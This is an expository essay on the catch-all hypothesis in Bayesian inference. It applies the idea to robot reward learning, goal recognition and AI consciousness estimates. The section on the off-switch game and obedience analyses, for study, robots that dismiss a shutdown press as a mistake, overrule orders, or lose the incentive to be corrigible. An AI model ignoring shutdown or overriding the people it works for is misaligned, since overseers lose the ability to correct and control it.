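As a precaution, the inspector can put "none of the above", known as the catch-all hypothesis, on the list from the start. Either it or one of the other hypotheses must be true, so the denominator of Bayes' rule covers every possibility. To use it, the inspector also needs the catch-all's prior and the probability of five positive tests if the catch-all is true.

Statisticians argued about both numbers in a discussion published in 1962. Barnard, in *The “catch-all” factor*, objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list includes every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else", and he thought this would work if one could say in good faith that "something else" was improbable. Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny lands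 heads given "something else". Nobody could say, and a hypothesis can't be used in the calculation unless it gives the data a definite probability.

Savage himself gave an example of how easily a list of hypotheses can leave something out. Asking for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, assumes that it has one. It might instead turn directly from a solid into a gas, or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' rule can still give probabilities for the various melting points, but only if we assume there is one.

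Dennis Lindley was content with such conditional probabilities. He said that if somebody proposed a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, statisticians would bring it in, and it would already have been part of a small reserve of probability, ε. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1 and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since mathematicians normally use ε for tiny quantities. He also doubted that anyone could compare probabilities that depend on different lists. Two pennies might each have a one-third chance of being fair, but if those chances were calculated against different sets of alternatives, they may not justify the same action. Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

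Savage took the prior of "something else", the catch-all hypothesis, to be very small. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony took nearly the opposite view. According to Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Shimony reasoned that science is difficult and frustrating, so the theories already proposed should have fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. Shimony also advised against giving the catch-all an exact number.

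Salmon's account of nineteenth-century optics supports Shimony. Physicists were choosing between two theories of light, as particles and as waves. The wave theory had great successes, such as predicting a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. But in 1831 David Brewster pointed out that some gases block light of one precise wavelength and let through light of almost the same wavelength. Neither theory could explain this. The missing wavelengths appear as dark lines in the spectrum, which turned out to be closely connected to the stability of atoms, a problem that helped to overthrow classical physics at the start of the twentieth century. Salmon comments that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong by Brewster's time.

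The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that such cases are typical. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well, so today's best theories probably have unconceived alternatives too. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, thinks the argument works without this inference from past to present. In his view, anyone who calls a well-confirmed theory roughly true has to explain why it would still look well confirmed if all the alternatives were known.

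Rowbottom adds that a missing hypothesis can affect how investigators describe their data. He imagines archaeologists in 1850 who have never heard of rabbits, which a virus wiped out in ancient times. The archaeologists find murals of what they take to be ducks and conclude that an ancient people held ducks sacred. Then somebody digs up rabbit remains, and the murals might show rabbits after all. Similarly, the inspector thought she had observed five infected dishes, but once she suspects the strips, she can say only that five strips turned positive.

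### The missing likelihood

Salmon considered the catch-all's prior manageable but its likelihood "totally intractable". The catch-all stands for every theory nobody has taken seriously, including those scientists have yet to discover. Some of these theories would make the evidence certain and others would rule it out, so estimating the evidence's overall probability under the catch-all would require guessing the future history of science.

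Suppose the inspector reserves only 1% for the catch-all and splits the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. If five positives have probability zero under the catch-all, the posterior for a careless kitchen is almost exactly 1. If they have probability one, it is 0.016. Without some idea of how likely five positives are under the catch-all, she can't say where in that range the posterior lies.

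Salmon avoided the problem by comparing theories instead of calculating the posterior of each one. Scientists usually have to choose between theories they already have, and for that they need only the ratio of two posteriors, which doesn't involve the catch-all. Salmon accepted that the ratio doesn't show how likely any one theory is to be true.

Rowbottom objects that doing better than the known alternatives has no obvious connection with being close to the truth. The objection is fair if the investigator wants to know what to believe or do. The inspector's ratio of 3.2 million to 1 for a careless kitchen over a careful one stays correct when contaminated strips are added to the list of explanations, but it does not justify closing the restaurant.

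### When it is safe to ignore unknown theories

Many philosophers who do want a posterior assume that they can leave out theories that are improbable enough. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that leaving them out can give badly wrong results even when their combined prior is less than one in a million.

An omitted theory would have added its prior times its likelihood to the denominator. No likelihood is greater than 1, so all the omitted theories together would have added at most their combined prior. Leaving them out does little harm if that amount is small compared with the rest of the denominator. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that an investigator can ignore improbable or unknown theories if at least one of two conditions holds:

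- at least one theory on the list makes the evidence reasonably probable, or
- she is certain that no omitted theory makes it very probable.

They suspect that neither condition holds in many episodes from the history of science.

The inspector's original list fails the first condition. Its denominator is 0.00016, and an omitted hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 can add more than that. If only two of the five dishes had tested positive, the probability of the results given a careless kitchen would have been about 0.02, and the denominator about 0.01. Omitted hypotheses with a combined prior of 0.001 could not then have lowered the posterior for a careless kitchen below about 0.9, whatever they predicted.

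Fitelson and Thomason illustrate the danger with an urn of 10¹⁵ balls, whose contents depend on tosses of a fair coin. If the first toss is heads, theory A is true, and every ball is marked A except one, which is marked Z. If the first heads comes on the second toss, theory B is true, and every ball is marked B, again except for one Z. The pattern continues through the alphabet to theory Z, which is true if the first heads comes on the 26th toss. Theory Z has a prior of about 1.5 in 100 million, and if it is true, every ball is marked Z.

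Someone now draws a ball, and it is a Z. An investigator who has left out theories X, Y and Z has omitted only about a ten-millionth of the total prior. The theories she has kept all give a Z ball the same tiny probability, 10⁻¹⁵, so the draw changes nothing and her posterior for theory A is still 0.5. The true posterior is about 3 in 100 million, because theory Z is now almost certain. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 in 10 million, but their own inputs give the smaller figure.)

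Leaving a hypothesis off the list can cause a large error even when the favored theory has a very high prior. In another of their examples, the theory that the Earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing has a prior of 0.999999. If every photograph from space showed a tetrahedron, an investigator who had left tetrahedrons off her list would still give the sphere theory a posterior of about 0.99999, when it should be about 0.001.

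The first condition is hard to meet with a large dataset. Even if a coin is fair, the fair-coin hypothesis gives any exact sequence of 1,000 tosses a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The investigator can instead apply the condition to a summary of the data, such as the number of heads, but she then loses any information in the order of the tosses.

### Adding a hypothesis after the evidence is in

Suppose the inspector has already updated on the five positive tests when she thinks of the strips. Bayes' rule can't make this new hypothesis probable, because a hypothesis off the list has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. She also already knows the test results, so updating on them again would change nothing. Clark Glymour raised this second difficulty in 1980, and philosophers call it the problem of old evidence. It is a problem because scientists often count long-known facts in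 favor of a new theory, and this seems reasonable.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a second rule, for new hypotheses, as part of what they call open-minded Bayesianism. A new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to each other. The philosopher John Earman had called this "shaving off" in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the everyday example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes a separate possible cause of patients' symptoms.

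The rule has two forms. In the vocal form, the inspector includes the catch-all in every calculation but leaves its prior and likelihood as symbols without values. When she thinks of the strips, she gives them a prior out of the catch-all's share, then applies Bayes' rule to the five positives as if the strips had been on the list from the start. If the strips' prior is 0.001 of the total for the three listed hypotheses, their posterior is 0.86 and a careless kitchen's is 0.14. Both figures assume that one of the three is true. Without that assumption, the unknown symbols remain and she can calculate only ratios.

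In the silent form, she leaves the catch-all out and treats every probability as conditional on the current list. When she adds the hypothesis about the strips, she chooses its posterior directly, say 0.86, and multiplies the other posteriors by 0.14. This is simpler, but she can pick the number without considering the five positives. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which she uses the silent form while the list stays the same and the vocal form when it grows.

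The rule doesn't specify when to add a hypothesis or which one. She may look for a new hypothesis if everything on the list has a low likelihood or a posterior predictive check fails, but she has to think of the strips herself. The rule also works only if the new hypothesis concerns observations she already knows how to describe, which may not be true in a scientific revolution.

Earman worried that successive theories would get smaller and smaller shares of the reserve, until a new theory had no real chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that the reserve has no definite size, so it can't run low. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, warn that new theories could instead get too much.

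If an ordinary Bayesian has the truth on her list, her predictions converge, with probability 1, on the true probabilities as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an open-minded Bayesian can lose this guarantee if people never stop proposing false hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the correct hypothesis is on her list. People keep proposing new hypotheses under which the next toss is certain to be tails, and she, using the silent form, gives each one a posterior of 0.2. Each time, her probability of tails is at least 0.2 when it should be 0.1, so it never settles on the right value.

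The hybrid can fail too, even if the reserve has a definite size and limits the priors of all future hypotheses, because people can design a new hypothesis to fit the old data perfectly. After 30 tosses of a fair coin, the true hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of about one in a billion, while a hypothesis designed to match that sequence gives it a probability of 1. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior of one in a million and the true one has a prior of one half, the new one becomes about 2,000 times as probable and largely determines the prediction for the next toss. After enough further tosses, people can do the same with another new hypothesis that has a still smaller prior.

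MacKay responds to the Sure Thing hypothesis by arguing that it must share its prior with all the similar hypotheses. That doesn't help here, because the investigator gives priors only to hypotheses that somebody has proposed.

Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. The investigator treats it as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as she did, so its posterior equals its prior when it is added, and only later data can raise it. If she also keeps a fixed reserve, her probabilities for the next observation converge on the true ones once the true hypothesis is on the list, but the proof guarantees nothing if nobody ever proposes it.

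To keep this guarantee, the inspector would need much more evidence before blaming the strips. If she gave contaminated strips a prior of 0.001, their probability would still be 0.001 after the five positives. She would need five more positive dishes before contaminated strips became more probable than a careless kitchen, by about 3 to 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn began from the judgment that she can reasonably stop ordering dishes and blame the strips. But Sterkenburg and de Heide mention the objection that using the old evidence counts it twice, since it prompted the hypothesis.

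An investigator can more easily ignore the data that suggested a hypothesis when new evidence is easy to get. Someone who studies a neural network can usually run it again on fresh inputs, but after a single incident that nobody can reproduce, the old evidence may be all the investigator has.

### An unknown theory of consciousness

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether to use a catch-all when they estimated the probability that AI systems are conscious. Their model, described in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combines 13 "stances", which are scientific theories and looser views about what consciousness depends on. It has 206 indicators, such as whether a system is carbon-based or represents itself internally. For most indicators, experts estimated how likely a system was to have the property. The model uses the relevant estimates to calculate a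 probability of consciousness under each stance, then averages the 13 results, weighted by how plausible experts found each stance. For the large language models of 2024, the evidence was against consciousness but not decisive. *The Economist* used a version with updated data in August 2026.

The average treats the 13 stances as a complete list, though Shiller and colleagues say it isn't. They considered reserving some credence for an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it. They didn't know what prior to give it or what it would predict about the systems, and these two numbers also caused the trouble in 1962.

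They also argue that the more general stances can partly stand in for theories nobody has thought of. Someone who expects the true theory to be undiscovered might judge systems by their overall similarity to living things, which one of the stances already does. In a footnote, they suggest creating an Unknown Theory X for each run of the model by randomly choosing which features count as evidence and how strongly. This could show how sensitive the average is to a missing theory, but there is no reason to expect the true theory to resemble a random one.

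An unknown theory would affect the result less here than in the restaurant inspection. The experts' ratings fix the weights of the stances, and evidence about a system doesn't change those weights. If Unknown Theory X had a weight of 10%, it could move the final probability by at most ten percentage points, whatever it implied. The inspector's 1% reserve could move her answer by 98 points, because her evidence also changes the weights of the hypotheses. Since the theory's effect is limited by its weight, the modelers could have reported a range without knowing the theory's content, but they would still have had to choose the weight.

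## A robot arm that misreads a push because a feature is missing

The food inspector thought of the contaminated strips herself, but a machine that compares hypotheses usually can't add to its own list. It needs another way to detect that the right answer is missing. Researchers have built and tested such a method for robots that learn from people's corrections.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and a person pushes the arm to change its path. The push is evidence about her reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much she wants them. Working out the rule from such evidence is called reward inference. The designers usually give the robot a short list of features, which are measurable properties of a path, such as the cup's tilt or its height above the table. The robot scores a path by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. It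 doesn't know the right weights, so it infers them from the push. Each set of weights is a hypothesis, and no set can represent a preference about anything that isn't a listed feature.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a person wants something that isn't on the robot's list of features. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm carrying a cup because she wants the arm to stay farther away from her, but distance from people is not on the list. The push also changes the arm's height above the table, which is on the list, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table and carries it lower from then on.

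### How probable is a push?

To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability of a push under each set of weights. Bobu and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and use a standard model of human choice:

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β[θ·Φ(u) + λ‖u‖²]) / ∫ exp(−β[θ·Φ(u′) + λ‖u′‖²]) du′

Here u is the push, θ is the set of weights, and Φ(u) is the list of feature totals along the path the push produces. The weighted sum θ·Φ(u) is the cost of that path. The term λ‖u‖² is the cost of the person's effort, and the integral in the denominator runs over all the pushes she could have made. If one push's total cost is 1 lower than another's, it is e^β times as probable.

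β is called the rationality parameter. If it is zero, the person pushes at random, and if it is very large, she almost always makes the best push for her goal.

Earlier methods fixed β in advance, so the robot could only infer which weights fit the push best, even if none fit well. If the robot also estimates β, it can detect that none fit. When the right feature is missing, for each listed goal some other push would have worked better, so the actual push looks random and the estimate of β is low. With β near zero, every set of weights gives the push about the same probability, so the posterior stays close to the prior.

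The full calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot notes how the push changed the listed features and finds the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed them in the same way. The estimate of β is then

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of a push, seven for this arm. The more effort the person seems to have wasted, the lower the estimate.

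In a simplified case, a person can push the arm down or sideways, and the only listed feature is height above the table. One person wants the arm lower, so she pushes down with a force of 3 and, by accident, sideways with a force of 0.3. A purely downward push of 3 would have changed the height just as much, so she wasted 0.3² = 0.09, and β̂ is about 11. Another person wants the arm farther away and pushes sideways with a force of 3 and down with a force of 1. A purely downward push of 1 would have changed the height just as much, so she seems to have wasted 3² = 9, and β̂ is about 0.11, a hundred times lower.

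The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that the push was relevant, meaning that the person intended to correct something on the list. It uses this probability to decide how far to change the weights:

new θ = old θ − α w ΔΦ

ΔΦ is the change in the listed features, α is a fixed step size, and w is a number between 0 and 1. In full,

w = P(relevant | β̂) L₁ / [P(relevant | β̂) L₁ + P(irrelevant | β̂) L₀]

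where L₁ and L₀ are the likelihoods of the feature change if the push was relevant and if it was not. (L₁ depends on the new weights, so the robot solves the equation numerically.) The older methods amount to setting w to 1. If they would raise the weight on being near the table by 0.2, a w of 0.05 raises it by only 0.01.

"The push was irrelevant" is a catch-all hypothesis, which is hard to give a likelihood, as the previous section described. Bobu and colleagues handled this in practice by recording pushes that they knew were about an unlisted feature and measuring the usual values of β̂. For L₀, they assumed that an irrelevant push changes the listed features at random. This gives the catch-all definite numbers, but they come from a few kinds of missing feature, and pushes about a different kind might look more efficient.

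### Recorded pushes and a user study

Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people pushing a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. They asked each person to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the cup's orientation, with one push per run. The arm did not learn during the recordings. The researchers later calculated what β̂ would have been with different features on the list, so the same push could count as relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another.

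The estimates were significantly higher for relevant pushes than for irrelevant ones (p = 0.0017). Estimates for irrelevant pushes were close to zero, while those for relevant pushes varied widely because some people pushed more skillfully than others. Irrelevant pushes still changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people did not intend to teach it.

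Another 12 people, all new to this robot, then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The relevant feature was on the list in one task of each pair and missing in the other. Everyone did all four tasks with both the old and new methods, without knowing how either worked. Bobu and colleagues measured regret, here the gap between the feature values of the ideal path and those of the arm's actual path.

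The new method had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing from the list (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the method's extra caution made no detectable difference to regret (p = 0.9991). In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since neither method could learn the missing feature.

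The study was a fairly easy test because the researchers had already used the missing features to calibrate β̂, and participants saw the desired path before they started. Participants didn't have to work out their own preferences or express a wish that the researchers had not anticipated.

### From single pushes to whole demonstrations

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along the entire path. The calculation can run after the demonstration, so the robot can compare every combination of weights and β on a grid. The three features on the list were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The grid had 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. All the sets of weights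 had the same overall size, because doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions.

Twelve people demonstrated how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. When they were trying to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the correct weights with a high β. When they were trying to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. Pooling the 12 demonstrations strengthened this result, making it clearer that every answer on the list was wrong. An ordinary posterior can instead become more certain of a wrong answer as data accumulate.

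The method failed when the participants started from a different position. They were again trying to protect themselves from spills, but some of their paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop. For one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. As with the maze agent whose exits were usually on the left, the wrong hypothesis and the right one both fit the behavior. Other participants took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and the robot gave those demonstrations a low β.

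The opposite error also occurred, with a goal that was on the list: keeping the cup close to the table. People lowered the cup gradually, but the best path under the robot's formula drops straight to the table and then stays just above it. A single natural demonstration therefore looked clumsy, and the robot couldn't clearly identify the goal from it, although it could from all 12 demonstrations together.

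### A missing feature or a clumsy person

A low β means that the person's behavior was a poor way to achieve anything on the list. She may have wanted something else, or wanted something on the list and pushed badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. A limitation they consider even more serious is that a longer and more flexible list makes it more likely that some wrong hypothesis fits any one demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to detect the problem.

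Even if the robot detects that a feature is missing, it can't determine which one from β. This single number would be equally low whether the person cared about her own safety, the noise of the motor or the cat.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address a related ambiguity by giving each feature its own rationality parameter. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at distances that vary widely between demonstrations, because she doesn't care about the laptop or because she wasn't paying attention to it. The robot looks for features that vary more than usual, says that it is uncertain how to handle them, and asks for more demonstrations.

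In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared this request with one that gave no guidance and one in which the robot first showed what it had learned. Naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a normalized scale, while the other two requests made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. These changes are small, and the robot always named the right feature in the study. The method can distinguish neglect from indifference only for features already on the list, so the robot cannot ask about a feature that nobody listed.

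### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot responds to a low β by prompting the person to teach it the missing feature. The person gives it "feature traces", short movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, she puts the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions.

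The robot trains a small neural network to give each position a value between 0 and 1, with earlier positions on a trace scoring higher than later ones. Every pair of positions provides a comparison, so a trace with 39 positions yields 741 comparisons, and a few traces provide a lot of training data. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it could not explain and updates the weights. The inspector did something similar when she added contaminated strips to her list and reconsidered the five positive tests.

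Bobu and colleagues tested the method against a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, using three tasks in which one relevant feature was missing. The feature traces led to more accurate rewards at every amount of data tested, even though demonstrations contained more positions on average than traces. In a simulated version, 12 people who were new to the method taught three features with ten traces each. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096).

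However, the participants knew which features to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away in annoyance may not be able to say what bothered her, and Bobu and colleagues note that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to demonstrate. The new feature also has to be a function of the robot's raw measurements, which are 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand. These don't include how full a cup is, so she couldn't teach the arm a feature that makes it move more slowly when the cup is full.

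The robot still can't tell whether it needs the lesson. In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot again asks for a lesson whenever β̂ falls below a fixed threshold, so a clumsy push can lead to an unnecessary one. This wastes some of the person's time but is otherwise fairly harmless.

More recent work lets people describe the missing feature in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model judges whether the current list of features covers the correction. If the list doesn't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. The model can then broaden the feature, for instance from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant.

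The researchers tested this system, called FLEX, in seven simple navigation scenarios. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behavior. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. When the same language model had to rewrite the list in a single step, it scored between 0.64 and 0.99. In a study with a simulated arm, 12 people typed their own corrections and rated FLEX significantly better than two alternatives at understanding their intent.

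With this approach, the person notices the problem and says what is missing, so the robot doesn't need β to detect the problem. The language model supplies common sense about what she probably means. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that relying on common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The study did not test such preferences, because the researchers told participants which preference to teach.

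### When the reward is on the list but the person is misunderstood

In reward inference, each hypothesis combines a reward with a model of how people act on it, much as each hypothesis about species combined a tree with an evolutionary model. If the robot has the wrong model of the person, every hypothesis on the list is false, even if one of them includes the right reward.

One such mistake is about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. Suppose the robot starts by thinking she is equally likely to prefer either packet. Suppose also that the preferred packet is worth 1 and the other 0, and that β is 3. The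 purchase then raises the probability that she prefers the flashy packet from 50% to 95%. It should have stayed at 50%, because someone who sees only one packet would buy it whichever one she preferred.

Freedman and colleagues tested five versions of this error in simulations. A person demonstrated a path across a grid that contained lava, and the robot was wrong about which paths she could have chosen. Regret here is the reward lost because of the mistake, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

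| Paths the robot assumes she could choose | Could she choose the best path? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of her real options, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. If the robot assumes the first set when the second is real, it loses some reward, and if it assumes the second when the first is real, it gains the same amount. The expected regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally common, but a designer who always makes the same mistake doesn't benefit from the cancellation.

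The last row is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose she can choose only between two long paths through lava and takes the slightly better one. If the robot assumes she could have taken shorter paths with less lava, it infers that she likes long walks and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst case less likely. If the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, the error is obvious, and the robot can fall back on a safe behavior.

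The robot can also be wrong about how people choose among their options. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error of this kind can, in theory, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations in a task with a continuous range of actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is as close as one likes to the robot's model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the data.

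They also prove a more reassuring result. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward strongly enough as the reward parameters change, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how strong the curvature is and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the earlier sections. With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.01, for example, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Roughly, the condition rules out people who turn away from an option as its reward rises and then come back to it as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation example that violates it, so the guarantee isn't universal.

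The simulated people were shortsighted, overestimated their control over events or were still learning the task. Small errors in the model of their behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true with data from 10 people who played a spacecraft-landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model moved closer to their real behavior.

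This is encouraging for designers working on better models of people, but it doesn't help with a missing feature. The proof assumes that the robot's parameters can express the true reward and that the data are enough to identify it. If the parameters can't express the true reward, the robot can't learn it, even with a perfect model of how people choose.

### Whether the robot still obeys

A robot with the wrong list of hypotheses may also ignore an instruction to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyzes a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let U be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth zero. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot can get by deciding alone. Suppose the robot gives an 80% chance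 that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting is then worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 8, so the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer.

This reason disappears if the action has a positive value under every reward on the list. Suppose the robot considers only two values for the action, +10 with a probability of 80% and +2 with a probability of 20%. The true value is −20, because the action would harm something that isn't among the robot's features. The person presses the off switch. Under the choice model above with β = 1, she would press it by mistake with a probability of 0.12 if the action were worth +2 and 0.00005 if it were worth +10. The robot therefore assigns a probability of 99.8% to +2, treats the press as a mistake and, if it can, carries on. Pressing the switch again doesn't help, because the robot has no hypothesis under which she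 is right.

If the robot had given the −20 hypothesis a 1% prior probability, one press would have raised it to about 30%. The action's expected value would have fallen to about −4.5, so the robot would have stopped.

Milli and colleagues, in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), study a robot that receives a series of orders and may disobey them. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, so a robot that infers those preferences correctly can do better than one that always obeys. If its model of the preferences is missing features, it can do worse, because it overrules orders that were right. Extra features are less dangerous because they tend to make the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey at first and check whether its own inferences would have led it to disobey. Frequent disagreement in this period suggests that its model is wrong,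 in which case it should keep obeying.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot can't explain a push, it could stop and ask, or ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring the push prevents the robot from learning something false about the table. But if the person was pushing the arm away because it was too close to her, ignoring her leaves it too close, so stopping is safer.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey doubts that shutdown should depend on inference at all. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to serve a person's reward function without knowing it in advance. Carey constructs cases in which programmers' mistakes in the list of possible rewards remove the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works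 correctly, even if the rest of the reward model is wrong. Carey also finds that simple ways of building such a guarantee into a robot that learns rewards have their own problems.

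## Guessing a person's goal when the goals are not listed in advance

The robot arm inferred how much a person cared about each feature on a short list. In goal recognition, an observer watches someone act and infers her goal, such as cooking a particular meal. The observer is usually given a list of possible goals. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that the standard definition of this task assumes that the true goal is on the list.

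A common approach is inverse planning. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and asks, for each goal, how likely a person planning toward it would have been to act that way:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′, g))

Here a is the action, s the situation and g the goal. Q is the lowest cost of any route to the goal that begins with a given action, and the sum runs over every action a′ she could have taken. β is the rationality parameter from the previous section.

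*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) gives an example with lettered blocks, in which the possible goals are towers that spell RED, BED or SAD. Suppose every block starts on the table, the towers read from top to bottom, and each move shifts one block. Someone puts E on D. Counting that move, RED or BED would take her two moves, but SAD would take four because she would have to take E off again. If her only alternative was to put A on D, and β is 1, her move has a probability of 0.88 if her goal is RED or BED and 0.12 if it is SAD. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.47 for RED, 0.47 for BED and 0.06 for SAD.

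She then puts W on E, because she is spelling WED, which isn't on the list. Suppose she could also have put R or B on E, or taken E off. For each listed goal, the shortest route that starts with her move is two moves longer than the best route, so the move has a probability of about 0.10 under all three goals and the posteriors don't change. If WED had been on the list with the same prior as the others, its posterior would now be 0.78.

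### Twenty listed goals and a language model

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on block-stacking tasks with about 20 listed goals each. The models saw 10% to 100% of the actions, in order but with gaps. The researchers told the models that one listed goal was correct and asked them to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score or tied for it. The researchers compared the models with a conventional method that counts how many of each goal's required steps have already happened.

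| Recognizer | Correct with 10% of actions | With 50% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting required steps | 44% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 46% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 33% | 41% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did best among the language models, partly because it often named several goals when it had little evidence (6.6 on average when given 10% of the actions). GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with 10% of them.

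In one task, GPT-OSS gave all 21 goals the same score, 1/21. Its stated reason was that the actions broke the rules of block stacking, so it could not tell which goal the agent had. The actions appeared to break the rules only because some of them were missing, and the prompt did not state that this could happen. In another task, GPT-4o also scored all the goals equally, on the grounds that the single action it was given was too little evidence.

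Scores that must add up to 1 look the same whether many goals might explain the action, as in GPT-4o's case, or none seemed to explain the sequence, as in GPT-OSS's. The scoring rule also counts an even split as correct, because the true goal ties for first place. Gusmão and colleagues therefore report precision as well, which would be only 1/21 for an even split.

*GRAIL* (2026), which learns a separate model of behavior for each goal, lists its fixed set of goals as a limitation. It suggests that handling goals outside that set would require detecting unfamiliar goals or generating new hypotheses along the way.

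### Proposing goals from what is on the table

People can guess a goal without a list of possible goals. Someone who sees a friend fill a kettle thinks of tea without first considering every possible reason to fill it. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, built a model of this ability and tested it on a word game. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word being spelled, which can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell.

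After each action, the program does the following:

1. It proposes a few words by completing a partial word on the table, usually the tower that has just grown. The completions come from a simple statistical model of which letters tend to follow which. If the latest action doesn't suggest a word, the program considers whether the person moved a block to reach another one underneath.
2. It simulates planning toward each new word and gives the word a weight, which is the joint probability of the word and the actions so far, divided by the probability of proposing that word. The division stops words from gaining an advantage just because they come to mind easily.
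3. It multiplies the weight of each older word by the probability of the latest action under that word.
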